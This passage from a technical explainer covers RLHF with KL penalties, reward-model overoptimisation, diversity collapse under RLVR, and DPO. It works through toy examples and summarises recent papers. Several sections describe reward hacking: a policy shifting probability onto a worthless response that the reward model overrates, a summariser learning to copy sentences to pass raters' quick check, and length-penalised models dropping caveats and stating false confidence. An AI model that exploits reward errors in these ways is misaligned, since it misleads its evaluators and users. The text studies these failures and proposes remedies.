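At β = 1 the projection leaves the model unchanged, and at β = 0.25 it moves all the probability to D. The target changes smoothly as β falls, but the best reachable policy jumps from one extreme to the other at about β = 0.48. A small change in the penalty can therefore greatly change a model that cannot represent the distributions in between.

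### The Bayesian reading

The formula for the target has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference policy as a prior over responses and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, which makes the target a posterior. Training is then variational inference, a standard technique for searching a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the general argument for variational inference.

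This reading separates two ways training can fail. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the trained model may poorly approximate a correct target. This reading also groups RLHF with methods that never update the model. For instance, generating many responses and discarding the unacceptable ones is another way to sample from a posterior.

The 2022 paper further argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this training. Maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, so the matching seems to explain the success. This is a good argument for keeping the penalty, but the Bayesian vocabulary explains less than it might seem to. In ordinary inference, a model of how the data arose determines the strength of the evidence, whereas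 here developers set it by choosing β. The paper concedes that its account gives little guidance on such settings. The account also doesn't explain why average reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

### Two limits on movement

Clipping and the KL penalty keep a policy close to different earlier policies. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch, so the comparison point changes with every batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as approximating a trust region, a zone around the previous policy within which an update can rely on that policy's samples. Clipping limits how fast the policy moves, but over enough batches the policy can end up anywhere. If each batch could raise D's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.05 to 0.86 would take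 at least 16 batches. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference and determines where training should end.

Keeping a policy close to the reference can interfere with keeping each update close to the current policy. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy under both constraints must stay where the zones around the reference and the current policy overlap, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves away from the reference. They replaced the single penalty with two, one for moving away from each policy, with weights α and 1 − α. On a dataset of requests for help, this raised the average reward from 9.07 to 9.52, and the share of responses that a judge model preferred to the initial model's from 81% to 88%.

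Part of that gain may come from a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty for diverging from the current policy drops out of their formula, which leaves the usual target with β replaced by the smaller αβ. That can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues also found higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the initial model.

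### When raters disagree

In practice, the rewards come from people who often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where random choice would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. With that much disagreement, a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right between about 73% and 84% of the time. It would score about 73% if labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% if every comparison divided them to the same degree. The reward models may therefore have been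 close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared reward. If 70% of raters always prefer B to C and 30% always prefer C to B, the best fit gives B an extra reward of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The fit would be the same if every rater chose B 70% of the time. At β = 1, the target multiplies the odds of B against C by 7/3, raising them from 2 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by (7/3)⁴, making B about 59 times as likely as C. The reward model averages over the raters, but the low β amplifies the majority's preference so much that the policy almost never produces C, which 30% of raters prefer.

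A single scale can also fail to represent majority preferences. If a third of raters rank three responses B, C, D, another third C, D, B and the rest D, B, C, then two-thirds prefer B to C, two-thirds prefer C to D, and two-thirds prefer D to B. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so a minority with a serious objection counts the same as one with a slight preference.

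The selection criterion therefore depends partly on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. They told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A separate group of labellers, who supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who did. This suggests the model had not merely learned the preferences of particular individuals, but the second group came from the same vendors, so its ratings are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

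### How optimisation exploits errors in the reward model

A reward model can be accurate on the responses people compared but badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose the example had a fifth response, E, which the reference policy produces 0.1% of the time, with that probability taken from A. E is worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 4.

| | Share of E | Reward model's score | True reward |
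|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Target at β = 1 | 2.5% | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Target at β = 0.7 | 8.5% | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 31% | 2.17 | 0.92 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 98% | 3.96 | 0.04 |

The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, but the true reward peaks and then collapses. A test on responses from the reference policy would almost certainly miss the reward model's error. The collapse can happen even if the language model doesn't seek reward, because raising the probability of overrated responses is enough to cause it.

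Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they call overoptimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth, and its choices supplied the training data for smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the curve

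gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of KL(policy ‖ initial policy), and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls. With larger reward models a stayed about the same and b shrank, so the peak came later and was higher. Larger language models gained less from the training but reached their peak at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the reward model would not by itself produce these curves. If the error and the true reward are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high score still raises the true reward, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires something more, such as errors that are especially large for unusual responses, as with E.

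They also found that the KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Similarly, changing β in the example picks a row of the table, but no value of β corrects the score of E.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range. The pattern held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. In their theoretical model, a policy's possible gain is limited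 both by how far it may move from the reference and by how many responses the comparisons cover, so the KL divergence that developers allow should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the experiments, however, they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train policies or use human raters.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses during training. If E becomes common, people will see it and mark it down. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times on comparisons collected this way. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but for the writing-style tasks, collecting new comparisons made no difference.

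Fresh comparisons can't correct the raters' own errors. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The policy may have learned to pass that test, and more labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

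### What happens after developers correct a bias

Developers often adjust the reward to correct a known error. For example, reward models tend to favour long responses, so a developer might subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else a length penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of λ.

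| | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated in the reward, and that suppressing one shifts optimisation pressure onto another. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy that has to be brief can earn a higher reward by dropping its caveats. Accuracy could also have fallen because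 shorter answers leave less room to work out the facts, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

The usual tests of a corrected reward model would not detect this, because they score a fixed set of responses and the harm appears in the responses that the policy learns to produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical results on a fixed test set, can succeed with one reference policy and do harm with another. They also re-examined a published correction for length bias. Over all the responses in one benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter responses higher scores, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original.

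A survey of 30 published corrections to reward models found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. The survey recommends optimising a policy against each corrected reward model, with at least two different reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the policies' outputs. This method can only detect a shift to a feature that someone has thought to measure.

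## Which of several equally good answers survive reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as running code against tests, replaces the reward model. This avoids many of the errors that a policy can exploit in a reward model. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so all correct responses earn the same reward, however much they differ.

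Suppose a check passes B, C and D in the running example and fails A. Always answering B then earns an average reward of 1, as does always answering D or using any mixture of the three. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, the objective has the same value for all these distributions, so it doesn't favor keeping three answers over keeping one.

### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

With a KL penalty, the best of the tied distributions is the one closest to the reference policy, which is again the base model here. For any distribution π that contains only correct responses,

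KL(π ‖ base) = KL(π ‖ filtered) + log(1/0.5)

where 0.5 is the base model's chance of answering correctly. As in fine-tuning on the base model's correct samples, the filtered model is 60% B, 30% C and 10% D. The first term is zero only for the filtered model, which therefore has the smallest possible divergence, 0.69. An equal split between the three has a divergence of 0.93, always answering B has 1.20, and always answering D has 3.00.

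At any positive β, the target still leaves some probability on A. The target formula for RLHF gives these values:

| Response | Base | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 | As β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incorrect) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B again stays twice as likely as C at every β above zero, but the tie returns when β is exactly zero. Dymetman proves that the target approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero.

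The same β can give targets with very different success rates, depending on the base model. A target that is correct 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the success rate they want, estimate the base model's rate from samples, and calculate β from the two.

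### Why trained models become narrower than the target

Trained models often keep less variety than the filtered model would. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse, a mode being a peak in the distribution. One cause is the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how quickly two responses i and j drift apart under an exact policy gradient with no penalty:

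rate of change of log( π(i) / π(j) ) = π(i) × advantage(i) − π(j) × advantage(j)

Two correct responses have the same advantage, so the one that is already more common increases its lead. In the running example, following this equation until the policy is 99% correct gives about 87% B, 10% C and 2% D. B starts out twice as likely as C and ends up about nine times as likely, although the check scores them equally.

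Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid where two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, found both outcomes early in training but ended with nearly all its samples on the one with more paths, despite a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong for training with a fixed KL penalty, because the exact optimum keeps B and C at 2 to 1. But when β is small, the penalty pulls the model only weakly back towards that ratio, and training can stop long before the model reaches it.

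Misspecification is another cause. If the model cannot represent the target, training has to settle for something else, and a small β favours accuracy over coverage. Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, of which the first three are correct:

| | Probabilities of the five answers | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
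| Balanced candidate | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided candidate | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 |

The balanced candidate is very close to the filtered model, while the lopsided one almost never gives two of the correct answers. But the lopsided candidate is correct 5 percentage points more often, and when β is below about 0.064, this outweighs its larger divergence from the base model.

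Dymetman also trained a toy language model small enough for exact calculation. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it cannot represent the filtered model, which covers all nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three sequences, each of which repeats one token three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. Among models with the same restriction, the one that best covers the filtered model's answers spreads its probability far more widely, but it is correct only 39% of the time.

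Misspecification explains only part of this result. A mixture of the three repeated sequences can be as accurate as any one of them and is closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. The final narrowing from three sequences to one must therefore come from gradient ascent getting stuck. Dymetman saw a similar collapse in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced that collapse.

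### Small reward gaps and lopsided starting points

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect optimisation would often produce a narrow model. Under the usual penalty, the target's odds between two responses are

p(y₁) / p(y₂) = ( ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 22,000 times as likely as the other at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the factor is above 10⁴³. A small bonus for formatting or brevity can easily create a reward gap of this size. If C received a reward of 1.1 for neater formatting and B received 1, the target at β = 0.01 would make C about 11,000 times as likely as B, even though B is more likely under the base model.

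When two answers have exactly equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the target policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the base model writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, so does the target policy, and lowering β does not change that ratio.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target distribution explains the bias towards 1, but it would still contain some 2s, and it doesn't explain why any run would end with only 2s. The other answer probably disappeared because of the path training took.

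*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability. The premise is correct, but a nonzero probability can be far too small to matter. In the formatting example, the chance of seeing B even once in a thousand responses is only about 9%.

### Does the order of the KL divergence decide how many answers survive?

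GX-Chen and colleagues show that, for a flexible model, the shape of the target distribution matters more than the choice between reverse and forward KL. The common rule that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them held in the first section's example because the model there could represent only two distributions, one broad and one narrow.

Reversing the penalty also changes the target. If the objective subtracts β × KL(ref ‖ π) from the reward, the optimum is

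p(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the running example at β = 0.25, this gives 11% A, 53% B, 27% C and 9% D. The ordinary penalty leaves only 2% on A. The reversed penalty therefore preserves more of the wrong answer, while B stays twice as likely as C.

The order matters more when the rewards differ slightly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 1.1. At β = 0.01, the ordinary penalty makes the better answer about 22,000 times as likely as the worse one. The reversed penalty makes it about 20 times as likely, so the worse answer would still turn up in about one sample in twenty.

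The rule is more useful when the whole objective is a divergence from the filtered model. KL(π ‖ filtered) is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability, which includes every standard language model. KL(filtered ‖ π) is finite, and minimizing it spreads probability over all the correct answers. Dymetman reports that *Whatever Remains Must Be True* tested a range of divergences between these two and found that those closer to the second gave more diversity but somewhat lower precision.

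### Remedies that change the target

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of rarer good answers. MARA takes the good answer z that is most likely under the reference policy, and gives every good answer y the reward r(z) + β × log(ref(z) / ref(y)). At β = 0.25 in the running example, B keeps its reward of 1, C gets 1.17 and D gets 1.45. The target then puts about 33% on each of B, C and D, and 1% on A.

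In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still followed the required format. In a test on open-ended chat, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.45 with MARA and 1.32 with GRPO on a reward model not used in training, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 to 4.14. With the reversed penalty, MARA scored 1.60 and averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer. A separate measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. MARA also depends on a reliable check. Its bonus grows with rarity, so a rare wrong answer that passes the check would get one of the largest bonuses.

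Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have in the policy gradient, so at equilibrium each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With the original rewards of the running example, the probabilities would be 25% for B, 25% for C and 50% for D, whatever the base model preferred. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, the method raised the share of solutions found from 16% under GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on block structures, and from 9.5% to 61% on logical rules.

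Their molecule-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard method, REINVENT, found one good molecule within 5,000 reward evaluations, and their version found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, and it found 100 good molecules within about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups must have differed, and the weak baseline may account for much of the gain. Inverse probability scaling also has to group responses into outcomes and estimate from a small sample how common each outcome is. If the outcomes are final answers and a mathematics problem has only one correct answer, the method does nothing to preserve different derivations.

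The evidence on changing the penalty is mixed. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that removing the penalty leads to reward hacking and that reversing its direction puts probability on irrelevant responses. They keep the usual direction but change the reference policy, for example to favour points where the model is unsure how to continue. This raised both accuracy and coverage on three mathematics benchmarks.

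Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that GRPO, two related algorithms and versions of GRPO with different divergence penalties improved at first, then suddenly lost accuracy late in training. They trace the drop to training that concentrates on one strategy per problem, where a strategy is a group of responses that weight updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent this concentration if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β.

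The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different solution methods for each training problem and penalises it when one method gains probability faster than the others. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with the best standard training method. GRPO with the same prompts but no balancing penalty also scored 43.3%, so the prompts alone did not produce the gain. The competition has only 30 problems, but Mesh Learning also scored highest on the other four benchmarks tested with that model.

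### Does this training only reweight what the base model can do?

The loss of variety has led to a dispute over whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training then raises one success rate to 100% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

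As long as B survives, losing C does not lower pass@k on that prompt, but it can on other prompts where the method behind B fails and the method behind C would have worked.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

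Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can achieve.

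*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. After prolonged reinforcement learning on varied and less familiar tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model always solved some tasks that its base model had failed in every sampled attempt. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had mostly been trained on standard problem sets that their base models could often solve.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can only change those probabilities. But if a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the target at β = 0.05 solves it about 99.998% of the time, and most users would call that a new ability. In practice, training has little chance to reinforce the correct answer because it rarely samples it.

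Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a way to reconcile the results. Training typically samples about eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is high enough to make pass@256 almost 1, so further training on that problem can only narrow the range of the model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

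They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, therefore trains mainly on problems with few or no correct samples. The table compares it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

| Benchmark | Base pass@1 | Gating pass@1 | Base pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | Gating pass@256 |
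|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

This is good evidence that training need not reduce coverage, but weaker evidence that it lets the model solve new problems. Gating roughly matches the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks, and its lead on AIME 2025 is three problems. Failing 256 attempts also doesn't show that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

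A trained model may still be able to produce solutions that seem lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training shifted the probabilities of a solution's opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The trained model could still complete the alternative solutions once it had started them. Changes aimed at the opening steps restored up to 38% of the coverage without lowering pass@1.

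The dispute was still open in November 2026. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue that training only sharpens existing abilities, although in their experiment pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% along with pass@1. Their better evidence is from simple classifiers they trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model apparently hadn't developed a clearer internal representation of such mistakes.

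*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that trained models often stay so close to the base model that a linear approximation around its weights describes them well. Hard problems added little to the average score but did the most to extend what a model could solve. The paper argues that long training on unfamiliar tasks gradually moves a model beyond the range where the linear approximation holds, which would explain why *ProRL* found new abilities where shorter runs on familiar mathematics had not.

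## Does direct preference optimisation reach the same result as reinforcement learning?

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the RLHF target to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to human comparisons in a single supervised stage.

### From the target distribution to a loss

Rearranged to give the reward, the formula for the RLHF target p is

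r(y) = β log( p(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z

This is not yet usable, because Z is a sum over every possible response and, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, is intractable to compute. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log( p(y₁) / ref(y₁) ) − β log( p(y₂) / ref(y₂) )

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference to predict which response a person will choose. The last step puts the policy π in place of the unknown p and takes the negative log of the probability of the person's choice. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

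loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w) / ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / ref(y_l) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The quantity β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) is the policy's implicit reward for y.

In the running example, with the base model as the reference policy and β = 1, every implicit reward starts at zero, so the policy predicts an even split on every pair. At the RLHF target, the implicit rewards are −0.74 for A, 0.26 for B and C, and 1.26 for D. Each is the true reward minus the same constant, log Z, so the differences between them are correct. As in reward-model training, the pushes on each pair balance when the policy predicts people's actual choice rates, which it does at the target.

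### What the derivation assumes

DPO finds the policy that is optimal for people's true rewards only if the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, the language model can represent that policy, the comparisons link all the responses that matter, and there are enough comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer response B to D must equal the log-odds that they prefer B to C plus the log-odds that they prefer C to D. If 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to D, then 84% must prefer B to D. A figure of 70% would violate the model, even though the ranking would still be consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three responses, they add the log-odds of the first against the second, the second against the third, and the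 third against the first. This sum is zero under the Bradley–Terry model, and triangle-curl is the average of its square over random triples.

They prove that the expected loss of the best possible set of scores exceeds that of an unrestricted predictor by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. For the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities among B, C and D, with each response appearing equally often, the bound is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038, which a larger network can't reduce.

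This failure alone does not make DPO and RLHF reach different results. If neither the reward model nor the policy is restricted, each reward function corresponds to one policy, and adding a constant to all the rewards does not change that policy. The two methods then make the same errors in fitting the comparisons and end at the same policy.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the methods can end at very different policies when the Bradley–Terry model fails. They derive an optimum for DPO proportional to

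( chosen(y) / rejected(y) )^(1/β) × ref(y)

where chosen(y) and rejected(y) are the shares of y among the preferred and rejected responses. The derivation treats the two responses in a pair as independent draws. That assumption already gives the comparisons a Bradley–Terry form, with log( chosen(y) / rejected(y) ) as the reward, and an unrestricted reward model would learn the same reward.

The formula shows how the data shape the result. Suppose 70% of the chosen responses are B, 30% are D, and the rejected ones come from the base model. At β = 1, DPO's optimum is 70% B and 30% D, the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would give. At β = 0.5, it is 48% B and 52% D, because D is much more common among the chosen responses than under the base model. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of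 the rejected ones made little difference.

The DPO loss contains no term for a response that nobody compared, so the result depends on which responses the dataset covers. Suppose the dataset compares A, B and C with one another but never includes D. If each response has its own logit, training at β = 1 doesn't change D's logit, and D's probability goes from 5% to about 5.3% only because the other logits change. The RLHF target for the true rewards gives D 18%. A reward model trained on these comparisons would not have seen D either, but the RLHF policy would sometimes generate it, and the reward model could then estimate its score from similar responses. The comparisons also have to link all the responses. If people compare only A with B and C with D, the data don't determine the ratio of B's probability to C's.

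Wills and colleagues give a bound that adds up separate errors from limited network capacity, triangle-curl and a finite sample. From it they derive a guarantee on the policy's accuracy, meaning how often it raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference policy. The guarantee is too loose to help much in deciding how many comparisons to collect. With 100,000 comparisons, scores limited to between −2 and 2, and 95% confidence, one of the two sampling terms alone allows the accuracy to be 26 percentage points below the best possible.

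### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens when the policy cannot represent the target. They show that DPO chooses, among the implicit rewards the policy can express, the one that minimises

Σ n(y₁, y₂) × KL( true choice probabilities ‖ implied choice probabilities )

where n(y₁, y₂) is the number of times people compared that pair. This is a projection with the truth first, although Gopalan and colleagues call it reverse KL. RLHF's projection puts the model first and compares distributions over responses. If the reward model is accurate, the number of comparisons for each pair has no effect on it.

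Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which will be easier to follow as "middle", "best" and "worst".

 The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to

middle: e^θ, best: e^−θ, worst: 1

The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces each response a third of the time. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ makes both the best and the middle response more likely than the worst.

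Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people choose the middle response over the worst. The policy's implicit rewards give this choice a probability of σ(βθ). If nearly all the comparisons are between these two responses, the loss is lowest when that probability is also 73%, which happens at βθ = 1. The table gives the results at β = 1.

| | θ | Middle | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
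| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middle against worst | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons best against middle | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the best response falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward drops below the reference policy's, even though every label is sampled from people's true preferences. This reversal begins when people compare the middle and worst responses more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so any policy with a higher objective must have at least as high an average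 reward.

The example assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation and a reference policy that covers every response, so the failure must have another cause. But a single parameter is an extreme restriction, so the example doesn't show how often a model with billions of weights has the same problem.

Neither direct preference optimisation nor reinforcement learning with a learned reward is always better, according to theoretical work by Shi and colleagues (2025) summarised in *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Learning a reward first can take less data when the reward is simpler than the policy it leads to, but direct training can do better when the reward model cannot represent the true reward.

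### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. Without a restriction, they could account for all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if added to the reward.

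In the three-response example, the middle and best responses must therefore have the same offset, while the worst can have a different one. The offsets then cancel in the comparison of middle with best, and that pair alone determines θ. At β = 1, this gives θ = −0.5 however often people compared each pair, whereas RLHF's exact solution is about −1. The two differ because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

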